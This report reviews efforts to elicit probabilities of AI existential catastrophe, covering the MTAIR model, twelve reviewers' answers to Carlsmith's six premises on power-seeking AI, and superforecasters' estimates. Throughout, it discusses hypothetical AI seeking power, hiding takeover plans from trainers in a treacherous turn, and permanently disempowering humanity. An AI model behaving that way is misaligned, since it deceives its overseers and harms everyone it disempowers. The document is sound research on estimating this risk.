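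A user who distrusts long-range forecasts would give the model's conclusions less weight, but would then face the difficulty of choosing a fallback estimate from outside the model. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 0.30 and the user gives it 60% weight. If the fallback is 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If the fallback is 0.50, the combined estimate is 0.38. Distrust of the model can therefore lower or raise the estimate, depending on whether the fallback is below or above the model's estimate.

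The team also planned to ask for a level of confidence, or a distribution, along with each best guess. For simplicity, they leaned towards storing this as a probability distribution over probabilities, known as a second-order probability. They had not ruled out other methods, such as giving a range of probabilities without saying which values are more likely.

Sometimes the team could capture an expert's uncertainty better by adding a link to the model. For example, an expert asked how fast hardware will improve might answer that it depends on whether AI speeds up the economy before HLMI arrives. The team could then add a link from economic growth to hardware and ask for a separate distribution in each case, since one broad distribution would hide that dependence.

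### Concepts before numbers

All of this assumes that experts understand the questions in the same way, and the team doubted that they did. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are of little use if the experts mean different things by the term or think the concept makes no sense. Disputed terms can also distort the sample. For example, researchers who aren't already worried about mesa-optimizers may be unable to answer a question about them, so the answers would come from those who are.

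The team's own drafts had the same problem. The takeoff module depends on whether HLMI is a few breakthroughs away or a great many, but Martin and Eth had not settled what counts as a fundamental breakthrough. They proposed using past progress as the scale. If AI has had three major paradigms so far and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, then "few" would mean at most two new paradigms and nine breakthroughs, and "a huge number" would mean more than ten paradigms and a hundred breakthroughs. They quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named four conceptual breakthroughs still to come. That counts as "few" if each is an ordinary breakthrough, but "intermediate" if each amounts to a paradigm. Martin and Eth suspected that Russell's breakthroughs were larger than the ones they had in mind, and that each might contain several.

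Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble worked on ways to find such differences before anyone gave a number. Their main method was pile sorting, which they adapted from anthropology and sociology. A session would go as follows:

1. The researcher gives the expert a set of movable cards, each bearing a term from AI or AI safety, and asks for them to be grouped in whatever way helps to make sense of the terms.
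2. The expert moves the cards around while talking through the reasons and any doubts, and can add cards for missing terms.
3. If a term belongs in more than one group, the expert makes a copy of the card.
4. The researcher asks what the terms mean to the expert, why certain cards are together, how the groups relate, and whether other people would agree.
5. The researcher keeps the final layout and notes of the conversation, and compares them with those from other experts.

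An advantage of such a session over a questionnaire is that participants don't have to accept the researcher's model. Goertzel, for example, might have put "AI loses human values" and "AI kills everyone" in different piles, and asking him why would have brought out the objection that ASI-PATH had no place for.

The team had not worked out how to summarize the results, other than by describing the conversations at length. Methods for analyzing card sorts exist, but the team said that these mostly suit clearer questions and simpler sorting. A common method is to count how often people put the same two cards together, which works when everyone has the same cards and uses each one once. Here experts could add and copy cards, and two experts could group the same cards for opposite reasons. Even a good summary of the piles would lack information the model needs. If an expert groups "deception"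 with "interpretability research", a modeler still doesn't know which way to draw the arrow, or whether the research makes deception less likely.

### Who counts as an expert

The team thought different parts of the model might need different experts. For disputes about definitions, they thought the relevant experts were mostly AI safety researchers. For other nodes, they might need machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. They expected to put some questions to several groups, because experts in different fields might disagree about how the variables are connected.

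They also distinguished skill at explaining from skill at predicting, since a researcher might be good at proposing how a catastrophe could unfold but poor at estimating its probability. The team saw good reasons to think that generalist forecasters had an advantage at prediction, and was interested in combining the two groups. For instance, domain experts could supply the model's structure and forecasters could supply the numbers. This would create a new problem, because a forecaster might not believe the structure.

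More contentiously, the team wanted to give extra weight to the conceptual models of leading researchers, whose judgment they thought much more valuable than that of people doing routine work in the field. That may be right in a mature science, but in AI safety, people who disagree about the risk also tend to disagree about whose work is important, so choosing the leaders could prejudge some of the disputes the elicitation was supposed to examine.

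### What the team finished

The team completed an extensive literature review and a preliminary version of the qualitative model, and got comments from researchers outside the project, including Shah, Helen Toner, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo. They tested their new elicitation methods on themselves but, as of 2021, had not yet used them with outside experts.

The team also asked the public for criticism. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the index to the eight posts, David Manheim (2021) described community feedback as a form of expert elicitation. The index shows only 26 comments in all, and four of the posts, including the one about elicitation, have none. Some of the comments were useful. One reader asked whether a node about "ML" meant today's algorithms or the ones that would eventually produce HLMI, since the answers for the two could be opposite. In the same discussion,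 a team member added a crux that the post had left out, whether the human brain is basically a scaled-up primate brain. These comments are about meaning and structure, which is what the team said it wanted first, but comments from a few self-selected readers can't show how common any view is among experts.

The 2022 summary report describes software that can accept probability estimates, but its abstract mentions none collected from experts. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated page by the company that makes the software, describes a second phase, then under way, in which Englander and others would quantify selected parts of the model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) came out of that work, but it used Carlsmith's argument and probabilities that the funder Open Philanthropy had already gathered from reviewers. A comment below it reports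 a workshop on the new model with research fellows from the PIBBSS programme, and lists their objections and suggestions but no probabilities.

There is no public record of pile-sorting results from outside experts, or of expert estimates for the nodes of the original model. In 2021 the team also said that a paper reviewing the successes and failures of past elicitations was being written, but it doesn't seem to have appeared either. The work may have been done and never published, or the team may have dropped it. The plans depended on favourable feedback and on finding collaborators. A later project, AMTAIR, said it was trying to automate the building of such models because doing it by hand is slow.

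The team thought the conceptual model might prove more valuable than any estimates, though they were also unsure whether the conceptual elicitation would teach them anything. The project's history gives some support to the first view. Drawing the map revealed that "breakthrough" was undefined and that the participants in a research dispute couldn't agree on what they were disputing. Neither discovery required a probability, and a number attached to either node at that stage would have been close to meaningless.

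But it is hard to tell from a map without numbers which disagreements matter. Yudkowsky and Christiano differ over whether capabilities will jump, and the map traces that difference through to several kinds of catastrophe. Whether it shifts the final probability by one percentage point or fifty depends on every node in between. Even one person's rough estimates, run through the whole model, would have given some indication of the size of the shift. The team was probably right to start with concepts, but they set no test for when the concepts were clear enough to move on.

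## Twelve reviewers' probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises

While the MTAIR team was still building its model, Open Philanthropy was collecting probabilities for a much smaller one. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher there, had reduced the case for worrying about power-seeking AI to six premises and assigned a probability to each. He made the draft public in April 2021, and a later version appeared as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Twelve reviewers, most of them writing in 2021, gave their own probabilities for the same argument. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

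### The argument and its author's numbers

The premises are about APS systems, named for three properties. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that the model of the world it plans with is accurate enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people.

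In plain words, with Carlsmith's original values, the premises say that by 2070:

1. Timelines: it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
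4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Each value is conditional on the earlier premises, so they multiply:

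0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as one caused by a dangerous system that someone builds out of curiosity, without a strong incentive to build it.

Carlsmith's probabilities have very uneven support. The 65% for timelines is a personal forecast that Carlsmith didn't argue for in the report, and readers were invited to substitute their own. Carlsmith admitted not having thought much about the last premise, which got 95%. Most of the report's argument concerns the premises in between. The third gets only 40% because a system can make it false by behaving acceptably in the situations it actually meets, even if it isn't perfectly aligned, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. On the fifth,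 Carlsmith thought that a world with a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI would be in a dire position, but that this much damage, only about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is a long way from the end of human control.

Carlsmith put little weight on the exact total. Entering low and high values for every premise moved it between about 1% and 40%, and the central estimate drifted between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient. (The form that went to reviewers gave the low end as 0.1%.)

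In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six printed values unchanged, so readers can't tell which ones Carlsmith had revised. Doubling either the third or the fifth premise, from 40% to 80%, would be enough to pass 10%. The fifth may have been revised, because Carlsmith told one reviewer, Nate Soares, that he was thinking of changing it. His reason was that worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it takes over may overlap more than 40% implies.

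### What Open Philanthropy asked

Four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel studied AI risk and governance at Oxford, Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are known for forecasts about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote as someone "less steeped in the AI debate". The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

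The reviewers were not a random sample, and Carlsmith doesn't explain in his published account how Open Philanthropy chose them or how many others it approached. Garfinkel and Soares had already commented on earlier drafts.

Seven of the 20 questions in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for a probability, one for each premise and one for the total. Reviewers first read Carlsmith's report. The form then summarized the report's reasoning in stages, each with a request for comments and a claim to assign a probability to. Each claim stated its conditions, so reviewers knew to assume the first four premises when estimating the fifth.

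Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for "rough subjective probabilities" on "imprecisely operationalized claims". It said it wanted only a loose sense of each reviewer's view of a claim, and that even rough numbers were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". A footnote used a bet to explain what the probabilities meant. If you think an event is less than 10% likely, you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the event happens.

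These solicited reviews lacked most of what the IDEA protocol and similar protocols add. The form included no calibration training, which teaches people to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. One reader of the published answers told the reviewers to do some, and linked to a training exercise on Open Philanthropy's website. Reviewers were asked for single numbers without ranges, so Thorstad's 0.1% on alignment difficulty could be a firm view or a rough way of writing "very unlikely". The reviewers had no group discussion or second round of estimates, and Open Philanthropy did not combine their answers.

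Carlsmith replied to reviewers in comments inserted into their documents, conceding some points and disputing others. Some comments were longer than the passages they answered. These exchanges are probably the most useful part of the exercise, because they show how reviewers arrived at their numbers. But no reviewer had to answer the questions again after reading his replies.

Some of the material never became public. Reviewers could send private remarks to Open Philanthropy, and the form let them refuse publication or withhold their names. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this format.

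### The answers

The table lists the reviewers from highest to lowest stated total. The product column shows each person's six answers multiplied together. Soares didn't fill in the form, and his six values come from a separate commentary, in which he chose them quickly.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
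|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
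| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.0005% | below 0.001% |
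| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Wallace gave the timelines premise the lowest probability, 10%. The computer scientist gave the highest, over 99%, though that entry may have meant over 0.99%, which would make the engineer's 90% the highest. A ninefold spread, from 10% to 90%, is large for the premise that the report argued for least, and the reviewers explained little of it. Garfinkel, for instance, gave 30% without elaborating. Nanda wanted the report to say more about timelines.

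Reviewers came closer on incentives. Thorstad gave 20% and Soares 100%, but nobody else went below 50%, and four people gave exactly Carlsmith's 80%.

The reviewers disagreed far more about alignment difficulty. Thorstad gave 0.1% and Soares 90%, and the next lowest answer after Thorstad's was Garfinkel's 15%. On high-impact failures, the engineer gave the lowest answer, 10%, expecting smaller accidents to prompt corrections before any failure cost a trillion dollars. Wallace and Soares both gave 95%.

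Estimates for the disempowerment premise also vary very widely, from Thorstad's 0.5% and the computer scientist's "far below 1%" to 95% from Kokotajlo and Soares. The computer scientist's tiny figure for the last premise may come from misreading the question. The other answers to that premise range from Aschenbrenner's 50% to Soares's 100%, and eight of the eleven reviewers who answered gave at least 75%.

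Wallace and the engineer both ended at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought that if they were, and if they proved hard to align, a trillion-dollar failure was almost certain. The engineer was confident about feasibility and fairly confident that alignment would be hard, but expected people to prevent the failures. If Open Philanthropy had asked only for a total, the two would have appeared to agree, though they would probably disagree about almost any policy that depends on when dangerous systems arrive.

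### How much the answers depended on Carlsmith's

Reviewers saw Carlsmith's numbers in the report before giving their own, and the form listed them again near the end. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, largely adopted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, writing that he would "accept" the last two. These three of his six answers are therefore only weak evidence of an independent view.

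Rohin Shah, who had helped to draw the 2019 diagram behind MTAIR, was not among the twelve but filled in the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah reported a total of 3%, or about 4% after correcting a value for the fourth premise that seemed too low. That is close to Carlsmith's 5%, so seeing the printed numbers can't be the only reason anyone landed near it. But Shah had given Carlsmith comments at an earlier stage, and one person's estimate can't settle how strong the anchoring was. Most of the twelve reviewers' totals are at least twice or at most half of Carlsmith's, so anchoring did not keep them close to 5%.

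### Stated totals against products

For ten of the twelve reviewers, the stated overall probability matches the product of their answers on the six premises, allowing for rounding and for the two missing values. This match is weak evidence of consistency, because the form asked for the overall probability last and some reviewers simply multiplied their answers. Garfinkel wrote that his answers implied 0.4% and gave no separate overall judgment.

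In the comments under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel later wrote that the 0.4% had surprised him and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that having so many steps had lowered the number. So his is one of the closest matches in the table, but his own sense of the risk was about five times the calculated figure. Asking for the total before reviewers saw the premises might have revealed more gaps like this, which would have been informative.

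Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but the stated total is 65%. Kokotajlo posted a chart of the distribution the six answers implied and said the real distribution was more pessimistic, partly because of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of long chains of premises to produce totals that are too low.

Soares had the same worry and tested it. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* mainly uses a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises: APS systems are feasible by 2070, they are much harder to build safely than unsafely, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower probability, filled it in to the nearest 5%, and got 69%. He thought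 both figures were too low because the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe.

The same person's estimate of the same risk therefore dropped by eight percentage points when the number of steps changed. Carlsmith's two versions give similar estimates (4.6% and 5.1%), but he had deliberately made them consistent. The eight-point drop is real but small compared with the gap between Soares's estimate and almost everyone else's.

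Lifland's total of 30% matches the product only because it covers the same scenarios as the premises. Lifland put another five to ten percentage points on existential catastrophes that AI causes in other ways. The remaining discrepancies are small and harmless. Levinstein's answers multiply to 11.4%, and the stated figure is 12%. Wallace's five answers multiply to 1.7%, so the probability for the missing sixth premise can't be low if the total is really 2%.

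Any single figure for the twelve reviewers depends heavily on how one combines their probabilities. With the computer scientist at 0.001% and Soares at 77%, the mean of the stated totals is about 17%, the median is just under 3%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. Dropping Thorstad alone would raise the geometric mean to 3.4%.

Multiplying the median answers to each premise gives 13.5%, nearly five times the median of the reviewers' totals. Most of the low totals come from one or two very low answers, which fall on different premises: Wallace's on timelines, the engineer's on high-impact failures, and Garfinkel's on alignment difficulty. Taking the median for each premise discards these low answers and leaves a set of moderate probabilities that no actual sceptic gave.

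### Why Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner, Thorstad and Soares stood apart

Garfinkel said his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was over the third premise. The usual argument for that premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Garfinkel accepted one version of this idea, that the best way to achieve a goal picked at random from all possible goals would usually involve harmful power-seeking. But he denied that this was much evidence about the systems developers would actually train.

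Garfinkel's simplest example is a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and choose among a huge number of speeds. Almost every goal the car could have requires turning the engine on. But if the trainers give negative feedback whenever it does so, the car will quickly learn to leave the engine off, and adding a million more speeds wouldn't make this harder to learn. Garfinkel also imagined an AI whose trainers penalize all forms of violence but penalize walking through a fire exit only at one door. It might learn to avoid violence everywhere but still walk through other fire exits, in which case it would be misaligned without trying to take over.

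Garfinkel also thought a trained system would have to change a great deal to go from helpful assistant to competent conqueror. Along the way it would presumably make some incompetent attempts at conquest, which people would notice and penalize. He was much less sure about systems that plan, because they could work out harmful strategies internally, where nobody would see the failed attempts. He thought it was still an open question where useful AI falls between planes, which crash unless someone works hard to prevent it, and trousers, which no sensible way of making them would cause to explode.

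Carlsmith liked the trousers example but was more worried about something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which trainers unknowingly reward a system for hiding its plans to seek power. The visible failures that Garfinkel counted on would then never appear. Carlsmith conceded that this is a fairly specific story and that it would be worth knowing how much of the overall risk depends on it. A likely crux between them is whether training tends to produce goals of that kind and whether people could detect them.

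Aschenbrenner differed from Carlsmith mainly on the later premises, giving 20% to disempowerment and 50% to catastrophe. He argued that a misaligned system would appear in a world full of other AIs, rival governments and armies, and that competition usually keeps dangerous agents in check. He gave China and Amazon as examples of powerful agents whose aims differ from humanity's. He also thought that computing hardware would be easy to control physically, since a navy can stop chip shipments and missiles can destroy data centres. For these defences to fail, many different AIs would have to deceive people in the same way for years.

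Carlsmith answered that humans compete with each other constantly and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future. He also argued that if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, so the failures would be correlated without any conspiracy.

Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50% for two reasons. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and win, so the AIs that did take over would mostly have nearly acceptable goals, such as maximizing GDP. He also thought an AI might well end up with better values than humans have. Carlsmith rejected both points, and expected even a small mismatch in goals to be ruinous once a very capable system pursued its goals to the limit.

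Thorstad's total is so low because of two answers, 0.1% on alignment difficulty and 0.5% on disempowerment. Like Garfinkel, he was unconvinced by instrumental convergence and wanted a more positive argument for it. He also doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. He later developed his objection to instrumental convergence in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which sets out five challenges to mathematical results that appear to prove that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. One of its targets is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, so the reviewers with the lowest and highest totals disagree about that model too.

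Soares thought the outcome could be bad even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily difficult, as long as solving it took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He expected that period to be chaotic. Developers might see a system drafting plans to kill people, retrain it until the plans stopped appearing, and carry on, or they might deploy something risky because a rival was about to deploy something worse. Carlsmith found the second scenario easy to imagine but thought the first would cause much more alarm than Soares expected.

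On the later premises, Soares argued that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being capable enough to kill everyone, so the world was unlikely to get a large warning. He also argued that the world would waste such a warning if it got one, pointing to the coronavirus pandemic, a $10 trillion warning that had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

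Aschenbrenner had drawn the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. Regulators paused a useful vaccine over very rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, even though these could have brought vaccines months earlier. He concluded that societies are too cautious about new technology and would shut down a dangerous AI quickly. Both men have their facts roughly right. Governments were slow both to approve new things and to stop risky things already happening, and it isn't obvious which pattern their response to AI would follow. Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but noted that nuclear accidents much smaller than the pandemic had set back an entire industry.

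### Numbers from 2021 to 2023

Aschenbrenner's answers give his views as of July 2021. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, which is most directly relevant to the first two premises.

In 2021 Soares defended his 85% on timelines by arguing that sceptics could no longer name many things that AI would have to master first. His examples were theorem proving and really good programming, and he thought good versions of both would be very close to human-level AI in general. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a discussion with Kokotajlo under the published reviews, Carlsmith cited a finding, new at the time but now out of date, that larger language models gained little in mathematics and logical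 reasoning. In the same discussion, Carlsmith put about 20% on APS systems by 2030 and Kokotajlo put 50%.

Probabilities of 10%, 25% or 30% that building APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would be hard to defend now, though some of the doubt behind them was about what counts as an APS system, which better models don't resolve. Low probabilities on the second premise, about incentives, also look less plausible now. Companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so much of that premise has come true.

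If both of these premises were certain and Carlsmith's other four values stayed the same, his total would rise only from 5% to 10%. Thorstad's total would rise to 0.00015%, and Soares's six answers would give 81%.

But the other four values might change. Aschenbrenner wrote that an important reason for his optimism about aligning APS systems was that he expected them to come late, well after other very capable AI, when people would have better tools and more experience. Soares likewise would have given humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. For both, an early arrival makes the third premise more likely as well as the first, so a reader who updates only the timelines column will probably get a total that is too low.

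Progress in AI has produced evidence about whether alignment is hard in the relevant sense, but it hasn't settled the argument. Researchers can now study real agents, and their methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect. Garfinkel could answer that imperfect systems make mistakes without trying to take over, and Carlsmith could reply that a system waiting for a chance to take over would look much the same until it acted. The fourth and fifth premises depend on how governments and companies respond to serious failures, which Soares and Aschenbrenner disagreed about. The sixth is mostly about which futures are worth having, and building more capable AI doesn't resolve that question.

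## Superforecasters on the same six premises

Most of the twelve reviewers were philosophers or people who worked on AI. Open Philanthropy also paid for superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on questions that resolved within a few years, to review Carlsmith's report and answer the same questions. It recommended a $231,000 contract for this work with Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the exchange collapsed.

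### From 21 separate answers to one set

Twenty-one superforecasters answered the survey individually in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. The survey was nearly the same as the twelve reviewers' form but added a question on whether long chains of premises bias the total. Seventeen of the 21 let Good Judgment publish their written reviews, identified by number instead of name.

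Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added judgments there. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for final updates and took the median of everyone's latest forecast. This process was close to the IDEA protocol and included the discussion and second round that the twelve reviewers did not have.

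Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), with a spreadsheet of the first-round answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | First-round median | First-round range | Final median (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 5% to 91.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 5% to 100% | 58% |
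| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 0.001% to 100% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 0% to 70% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 0.1% to 100% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 0% to 15% | 1% |

The ranges cover only numerical answers, so they leave out one forecaster who gave the total as "20% or around 0%". Another answered under two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers.

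### Where the superforecasters and Carlsmith part

The superforecasters' final answers were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and much lower on the last three. Multiplied together, the superforecasters' answers on the first three give a 42% chance that all three would turn out true, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's.

If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's last three answers imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' answers imply 0.5%, while dividing their stated total of 1% by 42% gives 2.4%. The superforecasters did not expect advanced AI to come late or alignment to be easy, though someone who saw only the totals, 1% against Carlsmith's 5%, might guess that they did.

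The superforecasters and Carlsmith are fairly close on the chance of a very costly accident. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, which is 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. They differ much more on the fifth premise, which brings the probability of permanent disempowerment to about 0.5% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith. A government that only wanted to avoid trillion-dollar accidents would have nearly as much reason to act on the superforecasters' estimates as on Carlsmith's.

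These comparisons use Carlsmith's 2021 values. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* later gave an overall estimate of more than 10%, at least ten times the superforecasters' estimate.

### Why the premises give 0.2% and the stated total is 1%

The superforecasters' final medians multiply to a fifth of the total they stated:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.002

Good Judgment took a separate median for each question, so this can happen without any arithmetic mistake. Suppose three forecasters answer two steps. The first gives 0.9 and 0.1, the second 0.1 and 0.9, and the third 0.1 and 0.1. The median is 0.1 at each step, so the medians multiply to 0.01. But the forecasters' own products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, with a median of 0.09. The product of the medians is lower because the median is low at both steps, even though two of the three forecasters doubted only one.

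The distortion ran the other way for the twelve reviewers, whose medians multiplied to nearly five times their median total. The same was true of the superforecasters' own first round, where the medians multiplied to 0.9% and the median total was 0.3%. So between September 2022 and May 2023 the risk implied by the premises fell by a factor of about four while the stated total roughly tripled, and whether the group seems to have become more worried depends on which measure is used. Neither change is good evidence of whether discussion changed people's minds, since new forecasters had joined. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime, which may explain some of the rise on timelines.

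Some of the gap may come from forecasters whose totals didn't match their own premises. In the first round, one AI expert gave six answers that multiply to 0.007% but put the total at 5%. Another gave answers that multiply to 0.4% but put the total at 15%. They may have been counting other routes to catastrophe or distrusted the multiplication. The spreadsheet has individual answers only for the first round, so it's unclear how many forecasters' totals still didn't match their premises in May 2023.

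The forecasters also answered some questions outside the six premises. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, which is lower than their 80% for APS systems partly because the two terms have different definitions. If AGI did exist by then, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. That figure covers 130 more years than the 1%, so the two don't contradict each other, but it is some evidence that the product of the medians, 0.2%, is too low to represent what the group believed.

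### Individual answers

The forecasters' totals in the first round varied about as widely as the twelve reviewers'. One was zero, the next lowest was 0.000002%, and the highest clear answer was 15%. Five of the 21 forecasters gave at least Carlsmith's original 5%. The superforecasters' 1% figure is therefore the middle of a group whose answers differed by factors of millions.

They were also sceptical of different premises. Two AI experts gave the timelines premise a probability of 10% or less. Another was certain that alignment would be difficult but gave only 0.001% to a trillion-dollar failure. A forecaster without AI expertise was also certain that alignment would be difficult, but gave 100% to the failure and 20% to disempowerment, and reached an overall estimate of 12%.

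In the first round, the AI experts' median total was 0.15% and the other forecasters' was about 0.35%, which doesn't support the idea that the low totals came from people who knew little about AI. The experts gave a higher median for alignment difficulty, 65% against 40%, but a lower one for high-impact failures, 13.5% against 40%. The widest gap was on the last premise, where the experts' median was 20% and the other forecasters' was 96.5%. With ten people in one group and eleven in the other, these differences could easily be chance, and it isn't clear how much expertise someone needed to be labeled an "AI expert".

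### What the low answers on failures and disempowerment rest on

A low probability of high-impact failures is mostly a prediction about what people will do, because the question already assumes that alignment is hard. A forecaster who accepts this and answers 1% has to believe that developers will hold back the unsafe systems, that the deployed ones will rarely meet the situations that make them fail, or that somebody will stop them before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. The anonymous engineer also gave the last of these as the reason for a low answer.

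Disempowerment is a much higher bar, since it requires nearly everyone to lose power permanently. The superforecasters gave it 5%, so they expected about 19 in 20 trillion-dollar failures to stop short of it. Anyone could easily reach that answer by picturing the failure as an expensive industrial accident, after which governments shut the systems down.

Base rates can also lead to a low answer. One critic who has talked about AI with a few superforecasters reports that they argued mainly from base rates, for instance that new technologies have rarely caused extinctions. The critic objects that AI belongs in a different reference class (the set of past cases used for comparison), because it is more like the arrival of a smarter species than like a new machine. If so, what happened to other primates when humans spread is more relevant than the history of technology. The choice of reference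 class probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 40%, and better data on past technologies wouldn't settle which class is right.

The base-rate argument is weaker against the fourth premise. Some wars, financial crises and pandemics have each cost more than a trillion dollars, although AI caused none of them.

### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith updated only somewhat towards the superforecasters. The written arguments he had read hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk is lower than he does. He was even less inclined to defer on the last premise, because it is largely a question of values.

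But he also gave a reason why he had to move at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, then lower numbers must reduce it, since otherwise he could expect in advance to be pushed upwards. The size of the reduction depends on how surprising the low numbers are. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters will come in lower, and would go up to 15% if they came in higher. The estimate x after a low result has to satisfy:

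0.10 = 0.8 × x + 0.2 × 0.15

This gives x = 0.0875, a drop of little more than one percentage point. If a low result had been only 50% likely, x would be 0.05. Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have expected lower numbers, and a small update is at least consistent with that.

### How much to defer

Carlsmith also gave one of the better arguments for deferring more than he did. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, more than about which considerations matter, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing. People can rarely explain in writing why they weigh things as they do, so if he is right, his finding the reviews unpersuasive is only weak evidence against the numbers in them.

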